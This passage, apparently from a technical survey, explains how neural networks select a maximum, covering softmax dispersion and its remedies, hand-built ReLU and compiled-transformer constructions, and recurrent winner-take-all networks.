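As the list grows, the second term in the brackets goes to zero and the required lead approaches 1/s. A winner that leads by more than 1/s therefore keeps its weight however long the list gets. Nakanishi gives the example of a list where one item scores 3 and all the others score −2, with s = 0.43. The winner's lead of 5 exceeds 1/s, which is about 2.3. At 4,000 items, ordinary softmax gives the winner 3.6% of the weight, and Scalable-Softmax gives it more than 99.9%.

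The logarithm also has some experimental support. Nakanishi trained a transformer with 162 million weights and let it learn any multiplier for each context length. The learned values closely followed a logarithmic curve. He then trained models on sequences of 1,024 tokens and tested whether they could recall a seven-digit number hidden in longer texts. The model with Scalable-Softmax did so with good accuracy in texts about ten times the training length, while the standard model failed on all but short texts.

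Dispersion can't explain all of the standard model's failure. For the long texts, Nakanishi also changed a setting of the models' position encoding by a factor of 50 without retraining them, and that change hurt the standard model even on short texts. Switching a model to Scalable-Softmax after training, or late in training, brought only part of the benefit.

Unlike the winner in a large set of random priorities, the hidden number also stands out from the surrounding text. A logarithmic multiplier is enough only if the margin stays the same as the list grows. From 16 items to 4,096, ln n only triples, while the gap between the top priorities shrinks by a factor of about 240. In the illustration above, tripling the slope from 100 to 300 would raise the winner's weight from 2.4% to about 7%.

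### Sparse, hard and tropical attention

Other remedies change the function that turns scores into weights. Sparsemax (2016) subtracts a common threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero, with the threshold chosen so that the weights sum to one. For the scores 3, 2 and 1, the threshold is 2 and the weights are 1, 0 and 0. When the highest score leads by at least 1, it gets all the weight regardless of the length of the list, so the ln n term in the margin law disappears.

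Sparsemax still needs that fixed lead. If 4,096 evenly spaced scores spanned a range of 100, it would divide the weight among nine items and give the winner about 21%, which is much better than softmax's 2.4% but still not a clear selection.

Hard attention puts all the weight on the top-scoring item, as softmax does at zero temperature. This prevents dispersion but makes training difficult, because a small change in a score usually leaves the choice of item unchanged and so gives no signal about which way to move the scores. Veličković and colleagues note that training large transformers this way tends to work poorly.

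Tropical attention also takes a maximum in place of the softmax average. The name comes from tropical algebra, in which taking a maximum plays the role of addition, and it rests on the limit

T · ln Σₖ exp(sₖ/T) → maxₖ sₖ as T → 0

For the scores 3, 2 and 1, the left side is 3.41 at T = 1 and 3.005 at T = 0.25. Mohsenvand also keeps a second quantity in the limit, the number of items tied for the highest score. This count distinguishes one winner from five equal ones, which the maximum alone can't do.

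One can also drop the requirement that the weights sum to one, for instance by passing each score separately through a function that outputs a number between 0 and 1. Adding items then doesn't reduce the winner's weight. But Veličković and colleagues point out that this makes ranking items much harder, because they no longer compete for a shared total. Horbatko's Sessa puts attention inside a recurrent loop, so that an early token can affect a later one along many paths instead of through a single attention weight. His analysis concerns how long a model retains information rather than how well it picks a maximum.

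### When attention is too sharp

Softmax can also concentrate too much weight on one item. In *SSA*, Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to judge statements such as "every number in the sequence is positive". The training numbers came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so few were larger than 3. When a test sequence contained the number 70, virtually all the attention weight went to that number, and the model wrongly answered that every number was positive. The models could classify the sign of each number correctly on its own, so the error came from the attention step.

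The cause is how these models represent numbers. They turn a number into a vector by multiplying it by a fixed list of weights, so a large number becomes a long vector and can produce a very high score. When one score leads the others by a wide margin, softmax gives that item nearly all the weight. Naim and colleagues suggest that a lead of about 4 is enough for this, but that depends on the length of the list. A lead of 4 guarantees the winner 93% of the weight among 5 items but only 58% among 40, the longest sequences in their training. Their diagnosis doesn't depend on this estimate, because a value of 70 creates a far larger lead.

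Their replacement, Scaled Signed Averaging (SSA), uses a function that grows more slowly than the exponential. A positive score x contributes (1 + bx)^p to the sum, and a negative one contributes 1/(1 + b|x|)^p, where b and p are learned during training. With b = 1 and p = 2, an item with a score of 10 gets 3.4 times the weight of one with a score of 5, compared with 148 times under softmax. If both scores are multiplied by ten, the SSA ratio rises only to 3.9, while the softmax ratio rises to about 5 × 10^21.

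SSA reduced errors both on sequences with extreme values and on sequences longer than those in training. In a language model with 114 million weights, it also lowered perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) from 21.86 to 19.73, though this result comes from a single pair of fairly small models. Sparsemax and a range of softmax temperatures gave no consistent improvement on the paper's tasks, which is not surprising, because sparsemax tends to make attention even sharper.

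SSA would be a poor choice for finding a maximum because it weakens the winner's advantage and its attention still disperses as the list grows. The proof of the lemma requires only that each item's contribution to the sum lie between two positive limits, which is also true of SSA when the scores are bounded.

The failure with the number 70 may be mainly a problem of scoring rather than sharpness. To judge whether every number is positive, a head should attend to negative numbers, but this one gave its highest score to the largest number. Changing the softmax temperature would not fix this, because it does not change which item ranks first. Naim and colleagues acknowledge a deeper problem, that attention tends to treat tokens with larger vectors as more relevant.

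### Dispersion and wrong scores

Mohsenvand's preprint of November 2026 separates these two faults by finding a task for each. (A third fault that he describes, the build-up of errors from step to step, affects only networks that apply the same layer repeatedly.)

To study dispersion, he used the card game SET, in which three cards form a set if, for each attribute such as colour or shape, they are all alike or all different. The layer is given one card and must find a pair on the table that completes a set with it. He chose the layer's weights by hand so that a correct pair always scores 1.5 above the nearest wrong one. A table of 8 cards has 28 pairs, and he set the temperature so that m/T equals ln(2 × 28), which is the margin law with δ = 1/2. At this temperature, the layer began to fail on tables of 48 cards, which have 1,128 pairs. When he lowered the temperature according to the law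 as the tables grew, the layer answered every test correctly on tables of up to 364 cards.

Layers that he had trained on tables of 8 cards behaved similarly. At 364 cards they were right on 72.0% of the tables, and with the same weights at zero temperature they were right on 99.8%. Their scores ranked the pairs almost perfectly, and nearly all the errors came from the softmax's nonzero temperature.

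Zero temperature helps much less on the priority-and-class task. Mohsenvand trained his own copies of the softmax network of Veličković and colleagues, and they were right on 17.6% of sets of 4,096 items. At zero temperature, the same weights were right on 36.3%, so removing dispersion entirely left most of the errors.

The remaining errors come from offsets in the score that favour some classes over others. The network processes an item's priority and class together, so the score can depend on both. Among 4,096 items, about 12 typically have priorities within 0.003 of the highest, which is close enough for an offset to change which of them gets the highest score. To test this explanation, Mohsenvand simulated, for each of 20 networks, a selector that was perfect except for that network's measured offsets. At 4,096 items, the simulated accuracy was on average within 0.5 percentage points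 of the real networks' accuracy.

His remedy is the layer that counts each item's larger rivals. The layer compares two priorities directly and passes on only a yes or a no. A learned test then uses that result and the two items' classes to decide whether the rival counts. A yes-or-no test has no useful gradient, so training uses the exact test to compute the result but adjusts the weights using the slope of a smooth curve.

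| Method | Accuracy at 4,096 items | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax network | 22.6% | Veličković and colleagues |
| The same, with adaptive temperature | 24.9% | Veličković and colleagues |
| Retrained softmax network | 17.6% | Mohsenvand |
| The same weights at zero temperature | 36.3% | Mohsenvand |
| Counting rivals, soft count | 42% | Mohsenvand |
| The same weights at zero temperature | at least 99.96% | Mohsenvand |
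| Counting rivals, exact count | at least 99.95% | Mohsenvand |

The exact counter was right on at least 99.95% of sets at every size up to 16,384 items, on each of ten seeds. It made errors only when the two highest priorities were identical in the computer's number format. Mohsenvand gives 62.7% at 4,096 items as the best previously published result.

The soft counter does badly because it learned how strongly to count each rival, and that strength varied with class by 1.2 to 2.7 thousandths. Summed over thousands of rivals, these small differences can hide a difference of one in the count. At zero temperature they have no effect.

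These results need some caution. They come from a single-author preprint, and the author states that AI systems produced the code, the proofs and drafts of the text under his direction. His softmax networks fall short of the published curve by up to 18.5 percentage points under one interpretation of the original training settings and up to 11.4 under another, so he compares his layer with the published figures instead of with his own softmax networks. The original networks may have smaller offsets than his copies, in which case zero temperature would help them more than it helped his. He has released the trained networks, so others can check the measurements.

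The counting layer's results are also better evidence of what its design can do than of what networks can learn. Mohsenvand built the comparison of priorities into the layer, so the network only had to learn to count every higher-priority rival, regardless of class. A softmax network has to learn how its scores should depend on priority from examples that include few near-ties.

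## Networks built by hand to find a maximum

Mohsenvand fixed one step of his network by hand, while other researchers have chosen every weight. Because the mechanism of such a network is known from the start, researchers can use it to answer questions that a trained network leaves open, such as how many layers it takes to compute a maximum, or what an explicit comparison looks like in the weights of an attention head. Mathematicians have mostly built these networks from ReLU units, while interpretability researchers write short programs and compile them into transformers.

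### A tournament of ReLU units

As the opening section showed, one ReLU unit can compare two numbers:

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b)

Training produces ReLU comparisons too, in the small recurrent networks of a later section.

In a plain ReLU network, the term b must also pass through ReLU units, because each layer reads only the outputs of the layer before it. A single unit would turn a negative b into zero, but two units preserve it, since b = ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b). One comparison therefore takes three units, or two if the numbers are never negative. With a residual connection, b can bypass the layer, so one unit is enough.

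For a longer list, the network can compare the numbers in pairs and then compare the winners, as in a knockout tournament. This takes two rounds for [3, 7, 2, 5].

| Round | a, b | ReLU(a − b) | ReLU(b) | ReLU(−b) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 1 | 2, 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 7, 5 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 7 |

Each round is one hidden layer, a layer of units between the input and the output. Four numbers take two hidden layers and nine units. Every comparison eliminates one number, so n numbers take n − 1 comparisons. When n is a power of two, the network has 3(n − 1) units in log₂ n hidden layers. A list of 4,096 numbers needs 12 hidden layers and 12,285 units, far fewer than the 8 million pairs in the list.

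The tournament returns the value 7 but not its position. No ReLU network can return the position exactly for all real inputs, because the network's output changes continuously with the input and the position of the maximum doesn't. If the 5 in the example rises slowly past 7, the correct position jumps from second to fourth.

The difficulty disappears with whole numbers, because two different values are at least 1 apart. ReLU(d) − ReLU(d − 1) is 0 when d is 0 or less and 1 when d is 1 or more, so if d is a rival's value minus the item's own, the result shows whether the rival is larger. Adding up these results for each item of [3, 7, 2, 5] gives 2, 0, 3 and 1 as the counts of larger rivals. A second layer that computes ReLU(1 − count) then gives 0, 1, 0 and 0, which marks the 7. The network uses 28 units for four numbers and n(2n − 1) for n numbers. Mohsenvand's trained layer counts rivals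 on the same principle.

### How few layers are enough

Mathematicians wanted to know whether fewer than twelve layers could find the maximum of 4,096 numbers. Every ReLU network computes a continuous function made of finitely many flat pieces, and Wang and Sun proved in 2005 that any such function of n inputs is a sum of maxima of n + 1 linear expressions, some of them with a minus sign. A network can compute these maxima side by side and add them up in its output, so the depth that suffices for the maximum of n + 1 numbers suffices for every function of n inputs that a ReLU network can compute. Arora, Basu, Mianjy and Mukherjee used this in 2018, together with the tournament, to show that log₂(n + 1) hidden layers, rounded up, are always enough.

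Mukherjee and Basu proved that a network with one hidden layer cannot compute the maximum of three numbers. Each unit in that layer bends the output along a flat boundary that extends forever, and the bend is equally strong everywhere along it. The maximum of x₁, x₂ and x₃ bends where x₁ = x₂, but only while x₃ is smaller than both. Once x₃ is larger, the maximum is x₃ and the bend stops. Adding up units from one layer cannot produce a bend that stops partway.

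The tournament does not always use the fewest possible layers. *Better Neural Network Expressivity* (Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues, 2025) gives a network that finds the maximum of five numbers with two hidden layers, where the tournament needs three. This disproves a conjecture by Hertrich, Basu, Di Summa and Skutella that the tournament's depth is the best possible, though other work has proved the conjecture for networks with whole-number weights.

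Their construction makes use of the additions that a network can perform between layers without spending a unit. The sum max(x₁, x₃) + max(x₁, x₄) is itself the largest of four sums: 2x₁, x₁ + x₄, x₁ + x₃ and x₃ + x₄. If the first layer finds the two small maxima, a single comparison in the second layer deals with all four sums at once. The formula for five numbers has nine terms built in this way:

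max(x₁, …, x₅) = ½ (P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + P₄ + Q − R₁₃ − R₁₄ − R₂₃ − R₂₄)

Each term is the largest of several sums of two inputs. For example, P₂ is the largest of 2x₅, x₁ + x₂, 2x₂, x₂ + x₃, x₂ + x₄ and x₃ + x₄. On the list [3, 7, 2, 5, 4], the five positive terms are 10, 14, 10, 12 and 10, and the four negative terms are 10, 10, 10 and 12. The negative terms cancel every positive term except P₂, which is 14, and half of 14 is 7, the largest number in the list.

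The cancellation works for any five numbers. If one of the first four is the largest, its own P term equals twice the maximum, and each of the other positive terms cancels a negative one. If x₅ is the largest, all nine terms equal 2x₅, and one positive term remains after the others cancel.

Bakaev and colleagues applied the formula repeatedly to reduce the depth needed for n numbers to log₃(n − 2), rounded up, plus one. The number of units still grows in proportion to n.

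In July 2026 Rueß and colleagues, in *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra*, used a computer search to extend the two-layer result to twelve numbers. They fixed the first layer to compute pairwise maxima and let each part of the second layer compare two sums of these. Since the maximum doesn't depend on the order of the list, they averaged every candidate over all orderings, so they only had to check sorted lists. In a sorted list it is known in advance which input is the larger of each pair, so the search reduces to a system of linear equations, which they solved in exact fractions. Substituting these networks into deeper ones multiplies the length of list they can handle by six with each further layer.

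| Hidden layers | Tournament | Bakaev and colleagues | Rueß and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 72 |
| 4 | 16 | 29 | 432 |

Rueß and colleagues conjectured that two hidden layers are enough to find the maximum of a list of any length, but a proof seemed out of reach to them with existing techniques. About three months later, in October, Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026) proved the conjecture in *Two ReLU Layers Is All You Need*, and with it that two hidden layers are enough for every function that a ReLU network of any depth can compute.

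The proof represents each function as a solid. The maximum of three numbers corresponds to a triangle, the maximum of four to a tetrahedron, and longer lists to simplices, the same shape in higher dimensions. Adding two functions corresponds to adding their solids point by point, and taking the larger of two functions corresponds to the smallest convex solid that contains both. A first hidden layer can make line segments and add them into boxes with slanted sides, and a second can join such a box to a single point to form a pyramid. Brunck and colleagues showed that adding some of these pyramids and subtracting others gives a simplex, except for some flat pieces. These pieces correspond to maxima of fewer numbers, so the proof can repeat the same steps on them until none are left.

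The result has appeared only in a preprint so far, but the evidence for it is strong. The team gives two different proofs. An AI system, Claude Code, translated one into Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and the team confirmed that the Lean statements match the intended claims. The team also knows of two other groups that have their own proofs.

### What two layers cost

Reducing the depth requires many more units. Zimmermann (2026) simplified the construction for the maximum in *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* and gave exact formulas for its size.

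| Numbers in the list | Tournament | Zimmermann's two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 units in 2 layers | 11 and 314 units |
| 6 | 17 units in 3 layers | 22 and 315,872 units |
| 8 | 21 units in 3 layers | 37 and about 497 million units |

These sizes are upper limits, and smaller networks can exist. *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* (Myrisiotis, 2026) gives one for six numbers, with 17 units in the first layer and 41 in the second. It places the numbers at the corners of a hexagon and takes pairwise maxima along the sides and short diagonals. A computer search found the formula, but the proof fits on paper because one can always rotate the hexagon to put the largest number at a chosen corner. *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks* (Safran, 2026) proves that with a fixed number of layers, the width has to grow faster than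 the list. The tournament's width stays in proportion to the list because its depth grows.

The number of layers needed also depends on the weights. Averkov, Hojny and Merkert proved that if a prime number p divides none of the weights' denominators, a network needs at least logₚ n hidden layers, rounded up, to compute the maximum of n numbers exactly. Ordinary computers store weights as binary fractions, whose denominators are powers of two, so the limit for p = 3 applies to them. For 4,096 numbers that is 8 layers. The network of Bakaev and colleagues uses only binary fractions and needs 9, so at most one layer could be saved on ordinary computers. To handle the same list with two hidden layers, a network would need weights whose common denominator is a multiple of every prime up to 61, and therefore at least about 1.2 × 10²³.

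The results above concern exact answers for every possible input. Approximate answers need much smaller networks. *How Many Neurons Does it Take to Approximate the Maximum?* (Safran, Reichman and Valiant, 2023) showed that with two hidden layers the width needed grows like n², as long as the weights are not extremely large.

A simple construction for non-negative numbers shows how about n² units can do it. The first layer computes ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ) for each ordered pair, and the second computes, for each item,

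ReLU(xᵢ − 10 · Σⱼ ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ))

In [3, 7, 2, 5], no item is larger than the 7, so it keeps its value. The 5 becomes 5 − 20, which the ReLU sets to zero, and the 3 and the 2 also become zero. The four outputs add up to 7. The method fails on near-ties. With [7, 6.9], the second item keeps 6.9 − 1 = 5.9, and the output is 12.9. Replacing the 10 with a larger factor makes these failures rarer but can't eliminate them, because two equal maxima are always both counted. Exact ties would almost never occur in training on random real numbers, so the training error might not distinguish this solution from an exact one.

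### A program that counts rivals

Attention heads can also make comparisons, and *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced a programming language, RASP, for describing how. RASP programs work on whole sequences, using operations that match what the parts of a transformer can do. Elementwise operations change each position separately, as an MLP does, and operations that combine positions correspond to attention. The select operation compares every position with every other and records the results as a table of yeses and noes. For each row of the table, aggregate averages the values at the selected positions, and selector_width counts the yeses.

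A program for the maximum needs four lines:

```
larger = select(tokens, tokens, >)
rivals = selector_width(larger)
winner = (rivals == 0)
answer = aggregate(select(winner, true, ==), tokens)
```

For each item, the first line marks the larger items and the second counts them. The third flags the item with a count of zero, and the fourth copies that item's number to every position. If the largest number is 7 and it appears twice, both 7s have a count of zero, and their average is still 7.

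Tracr, a compiler by Lindner and colleagues (2023), turns RASP programs into transformer weights. It gives each variable its own coordinates in the vector that a transformer keeps at each position. A variable with 64 possible values takes 64 coordinates, with one set to 1 and the others to 0.

With this representation, the select step is easy to write as a QK circuit. Its score table has a row for each possible query number and a column for each possible attended number. Each entry is a large constant, such as 100, if the attended number is larger than the query number, and 0 otherwise. The trained Max-of-K models lack this staircase pattern. After softmax, attention is nearly uniform over the selected positions and practically zero elsewhere.

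Counting is harder because attention computes averages. If every item had a value of 1, the head would output 1 whether it selected one rival or three. Tracr solves this by adding a token at the start of the sequence, which every position selects along with its rivals. The start token has a value of 1 and all others have 0. A position with w rivals splits its attention equally among w + 1 tokens, so the head outputs 1/(w + 1).

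| Item | Larger rivals | Output of the head | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7, 5 | 1/3 | 2 |
| 7 | none | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3, 7, 5 | 1/4 | 3 |
| 5 | 7 | 1/2 | 1 |

An MLP then converts the fractions back into counts, using pairs of ReLU units to form a steep step between each pair of neighbouring fractions. The steps have to get steeper as the counts rise, since 1/100 and 1/101 are much closer together than 1 and 1/2. To find the maximum, though, the network only has to distinguish a count of zero from all others. One unit is enough for this, since 2 · ReLU(x − 1/2) is 1 for the 7 and 0 for the rest. A second attention layer attends to the flagged position and copies its number.

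The program requires each position to attend to the whole list, but in a GPT-type model a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The 3 comes first, so it would have no larger numbers to count. Both the 3 and the 7 would then have a count of zero, and the program would return their average, 5.

### When softmax can imitate exact selection

RASP selects positions exactly, while softmax always leaves some weight on the positions that a RASP program excludes. *Transformers as Transducers* (2024) defines exact attention, called average-hard or saturated attention, as attention that puts equal weight on the highest-scoring positions and none on the rest. Whether ordinary attention can replace it depends on the size of the list, as in the margin law.

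*Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) starts from an obstacle that Hahn found in 2020. If a transformer has softmax attention, fixed weights and bounded position vectors, and its other parts can't magnify small differences without limit, then changing one of its n input symbols changes any output by at most an amount proportional to 1/n. But changing one item in a list from 5 to 9 can raise the maximum from 7 to 9, however long the list is.

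Getting past the obstacle requires giving up one of its conditions. Yang and colleagues lower the temperature as the list gets longer, or let the position vectors grow with the list's length, which has a similar effect. The required temperature depends on the smallest margin, not counting ties at the top. They prove that a temperature not much lower than this margin is enough for a transformer with softmax attention to approximate any transformer with average-hard attention, using the same weights.

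In the rival-counting program, all scores are 0 or 1 before scaling, so the margin is always 1, even if the top two numbers in the list are neighbours. An item without larger rivals puts a weight of 1/(1 + n · exp(−1/T)) on the start token, while an item with at least one puts at most 1/2 there. To keep the first weight above 3/4, 1/T has to be at least ln(3n), which is 2.5 for 4 items and 9.4 for 4,096. This increase is modest, whereas the network of Veličković and colleagues would have needed scores about 240 times as steep over a similar range. The comparison is a little unfair, because the program relies on a table with a row and a column for each number in a fixed set, and random priorities between 0 and 1 have no such table.

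Computing a full count requires a lower temperature than testing for zero. Attention can supply the average c/n, where c is the count, and the network has to recover c from it. Yang and colleagues do this by looking up position c in the list, giving each position j a score proportional to (2cj − j²)/n, which is highest at j = c. For c = 2 and n = 4, the scores of the four positions are 3/4, 1, 3/4 and 0, so the second position scores highest. Dividing by n leaves a gap of only 1/n between the best position and its neighbours, so the temperature has to fall like 1/n, which is much faster than 1/ln n.

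Breaking ties has the same drawback. To select only the last of several equal maxima, their construction adds a small bonus to each score, j/(2n) for position j. In [3, 7, 2, 7] the bonuses of the two 7s are 0.25 and 0.5, which is enough to select the last one if the temperature is low. The bonuses of adjacent positions differ by only 1/(2n), which shrinks as n grows.

The approximations can be chained over many layers if each intermediate result is a yes or a no, because an MLP can round 0.9 to 1 and 0.1 to 0. The program above uses only yes-or-no results until its last step. Transformers that pass on real numbers can't correct errors this way, so the errors can accumulate.

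### Compiled models as test cases

A compiled model is useful to interpretability researchers because they already know how it works. If a method for finding mechanisms identifies some part of the network as important, they can check that result against the program the model was compiled from.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested their algorithm ACDC on two models they compiled with Tracr, one that reversed a list and one that computed the fraction of x's up to each position. ACDC works backwards from the output. For each connection between two parts of the model, it replaces the activation that passes along it and permanently deletes the connection if the output hardly changes. The remaining connections are the proposed mechanism.

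ACDC did poorly on both compiled models when Conmy and colleagues replaced activations with those from a different input, the usual choice for language models. When they used zeros instead, ACDC recovered both mechanisms perfectly, at any threshold above zero for what counts as a change.

A likely reason is that two inputs can share the value a connection carries. For example, when testing the maximum program on [3, 7, 2, 5] with activations from [2, 7, 3, 5], the second item has a count of zero in both lists, so replacing its count changes nothing and the counting step looks unnecessary there. Replacing activations with zeros avoids this because a compiled model stores each variable in its own coordinates, and unused coordinates are already exactly zero. Trained networks don't have this layout. Conmy and colleagues prefer activations from other inputs, arguing that zeros can push a trained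 model into states it never reaches in normal use. So a method that recovers a compiled program perfectly may still do badly on a trained network.

Training need not produce weights like Tracr's, because it rewards correct answers and many different sets of weights give the same answers. The Max-of-K models work without the compiled program's MLP and second attention layer, and their 32-entry vectors are too small to give each number its own coordinate. They are also too small for an exact staircase, since a 64-by-64 table of that shape has 63 independent rows and a score table that passes through 32-entry vectors can have at most 32. An approximate staircase might fit, but a single rising row of scores is much simpler and also works. The two-layer ReLU networks are an even clearer case, since gradient descent would have to find hundreds of millions of weights that cancel exactly.

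One response is to train networks that can always be translated into programs. In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen restricted each attention head to a simple rule on named variables, trained the network with a method that gradually forces discrete choices, and translated the result into Python. Their networks learned several tasks, including sorting short lists. The rule for such a head matches each query value to a single key value, as in "if the number here is 3, attend to 5", so the head can't mark every larger rival in one step. A network that uses only such heads would have to spread the comparison over several of them.

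## Recurrent networks in which units inhibit each other

Feedforward networks and transformers must find a maximum within a fixed number of layers, whereas a recurrent network can apply the same weights repeatedly until only one item is left. In the standard design, the units inhibit each other, as in the four-unit example in the opening section.

The idea came from models of the brain. *Contour Enhancement, Short Term Memory, and Constancies in Reverberating Neural Networks* (Grossberg, 1973) analyses "on-center off-surround" networks, in which a cell excites itself or its close neighbours and inhibits the cells around them. By the 1980s engineers were using the same principle for pattern recognition. *An Introduction to Computing with Neural Nets* (Lippmann, 1987) describes the Hamming net, a classifier whose first layer counts how many bits the input shares with each stored pattern. A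 second network, MAXNET, then finds the largest count. The counts set the starting activities of MAXNET's units, the input then disappears, and the units inhibit each other until only one is above zero.

### The update rule

At every step, each MAXNET unit keeps its own activity and loses a fixed share ε of the summed activity of its rivals:

xᵢ ← ReLU(xᵢ − ε · Σⱼ xⱼ), where the sum runs over all j other than i

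The designer does not train these weights and only has to choose ε, which must be small enough to keep the leader's activity above zero. No rival is more active than the leader, so the n − 1 rivals together have at most n − 1 times its activity, and the leader survives whenever ε is below 1/(n − 1). Leung (2007) recommends 1/(n − 1) itself in the course notes *Fixed Weight Competitive Nets*, because a larger ε drives the losers to zero sooner. At that value the leader still survives unless all the units are tied.

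Leung runs MAXNET on four units that start at 0.6, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4. It takes five steps with ε = 0.2 and three with ε = 0.3. Any ε from 3/7 up to but not including 2/3 finishes in one step. At 2/3 or above, all four units drop to zero on the first step, leaving no winner. A value that works on one list can fail on another. With ε = 0.5, the network picks the right winner from Leung's list, but on 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7, inhibition subtracts 1.05 from the leading unit's 0.8, and every unit drops to zero.

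With only two units, ε can be 1. A single step then leaves ReLU(a − b) in one unit and ReLU(b − a) in the other, which is the pairwise comparison from the previous section.

### Close races take longer

If two units are both active before and after a step, every other unit takes the same amount from each of them. Only their inhibition of each other changes the difference between them:

new (xᵢ − xⱼ) = (1 + ε) · (xᵢ − xⱼ)

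The difference keeps its sign and grows by the same factor at every step, so the order of the units never reverses. Here is a run on [0.6, 0.5, 0.3] with ε = 0.3.

| Step | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 1 minus unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.360 | 0.230 | 0 | 0.130 |
| 2 | 0.291 | 0.122 | 0 | 0.169 |
| 3 | 0.254 | 0.035 | 0 | 0.220 |
| 4 | 0.244 | 0 | 0 | 0.244 |

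The third unit falls silent at step 1 and the second at step 4. If the second unit starts at 0.59 instead, it stays active until step 8.

A short calculation gives the settling time for two remaining units. Their difference d grows by the factor 1 + ε at each step, while their sum s shrinks by the factor 1 − ε. The smaller unit reaches zero when the difference has caught up with the sum, so the number of steps is

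ln(s/d) / ln((1 + ε)/(1 − ε)), rounded up

The settling time therefore grows with the logarithm of one over the gap. With ε = 0.3, making the gap ten times smaller adds about 3.7 steps.

| Second unit starts at | Gap | Second unit falls silent at step | Winner's final activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.244 |
| 0.59 | 0.01 | 8 | 0.068 |
| 0.599 | 0.001 | 12 | 0.018 |
| 0.5999 | 0.0001 | 15 | 0.005 |

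A near-tie also weakens the winner, because the two units inhibit each other for longer. In an exact tie both units shrink towards zero for ever and neither wins. An attention head handles near-ties differently: it always finishes in one step, but it divides its weight between the two items. (A later section takes up settling time as a test of whether a network compares.)

MAXNET is slow on long lists because the limit on ε falls as the list grows. With 4,096 units, ε can be at most 1/4,095. Once only two units are left, a gap one-tenth as large takes about 4,700 more steps to resolve. The low limit keeps thousands of units with nearly equal activations from silencing the leading unit, but most units become inactive early. A network that raised ε as units dropped out could finish much sooner.

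Still, MAXNET needs only one unit per item. Maass (2000), in *On the Computational Power of Winner-Take-All*, proved that a feedforward circuit of threshold gates, which output only 0 or 1, needs at least n(n − 1)/2 + n gates to mark the position of the largest of n numbers when n is 3 or more. That is 10 gates for four numbers and about 8.4 million for 4,096. When the two largest numbers are nearly equal, some gate must switch its output as their order reverses. Maass shows that this gate can't take any of the other numbers as input, so each pair needs its own gate. The bound doesn't apply to MAXNET, because its units have graded outputs.

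### One inhibitor for all, and more than one winner

Direct mutual inhibition takes a connection from every unit to every other, which is 9,900 connections for 100 units. The update rule can be rewritten to avoid most of them:

xᵢ ← ReLU((1 + ε) · xᵢ − ε · Σₖ xₖ), where the sum now includes unit i

The subtracted amount is now the same for every unit, so one inhibitory unit can add up all the activity and send the total back to every unit. Each unit also has to excite itself with a weight of 1 + ε. For 100 units this takes 300 connections, 100 of them self-connections. Maass describes a 1989 chip by Lazzaro and colleagues that approximates winner-take-all in a similar way, by adding currents on one shared wire, with two transistors per input.

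Shared inhibition is also closer to the anatomy of the cortex, where, according to Maass, at most 15% of neurons are inhibitory and most of those connect only to nearby cells. He found that a circuit loses very little computing power if competition is its only form of inhibition. A single gate that marks the k largest of a set of sums with only positive weights can replace any two-layer circuit of threshold gates, except on a negligible set of inputs. A gate that gives each input a graded output based on its rank can approximate any continuous function.

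Such a gate is a soft form of winner-take-all. A simpler way to make competition soft is to keep the input on and the inhibition weak. Suppose two units receive constant inputs of 0.6 and 0.5, and each unit drifts towards ReLU(its input − β × the other unit's activity). With β = 0.5, they settle at 0.467 and 0.267. The ratio between the units rises from 1.2 in their inputs to 1.75 in their activities, but the losing unit stays active.

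With β = 1.5, the result depends on the starting state. If both units start silent, the first settles at 0.6 and the second falls silent. But if the second unit is already active at 0.5 when the 0.6 arrives, it inhibits the first unit by 0.75 and keeps it silent, so the smaller input wins. The first unit's input would have to exceed 0.75 to take over. Strong inhibition gives the network a memory of its earlier choice, so it no longer always finds the maximum.

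When β is below 1, the difference between two active units settles at a level that depends on the inputs. When β is above 1, the difference grows until one unit is silent. Hahnloser, Sarpeshkar and colleagues (2000), in *Digital selection and analogue amplification coexist in a cortex-inspired silicon circuit*, built a chip that uses such growing differences to select a group of active units, which still respond in proportion to their input. The chip has 16 excitatory units in a ring, each of which excites itself and its neighbours, and one shared inhibitory unit. When two separate places on the ring receive inputs of clearly different strength, the chip responds to the stronger input and suppresses its response to the other. When the inputs are about equal, it keeps responding to the one it selected before.

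Which units can stay active together depends on the weights. *Permitted and Forbidden Sets in Symmetric Threshold-Linear Networks* (Hahnloser and Seung) analyzes this for networks in which the connection between two units has the same strength in both directions. In the two-unit example, the units can stay active together at β = 0.5, which makes the pair a permitted set, but not at β = 1.5, which makes it a forbidden set. A designer can use this to make whole groups compete. *Learning winner-take-all competition between groups of neurons in lateral inhibitory networks* (Xie, Hahnloser and Seung) gives a formula for inhibitory weights that generally let one chosen group win together, even if the groups overlap.

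### A choice as two stable states

Neuroscientists use the same kind of competition to explain how animals choose between two options. In a common experiment, monkeys watch a cloud of moving dots, some of which move together to the left or right, and report that direction with an eye movement. In 2002 Xiao-Jing Wang modeled this task with simulated spiking neurons. One pool of excitatory cells receives the evidence for "left" and another the evidence for "right". *The Effects of Evidence Bounds on Decision-Making* contrasts his design with an earlier model in which the two sides inhibit each other directly. In Wang's model, both pools excite a common pool of inhibitory cells, which inhibits them both. The winning pool ends at a high firing rate and the losing pool at a low one.

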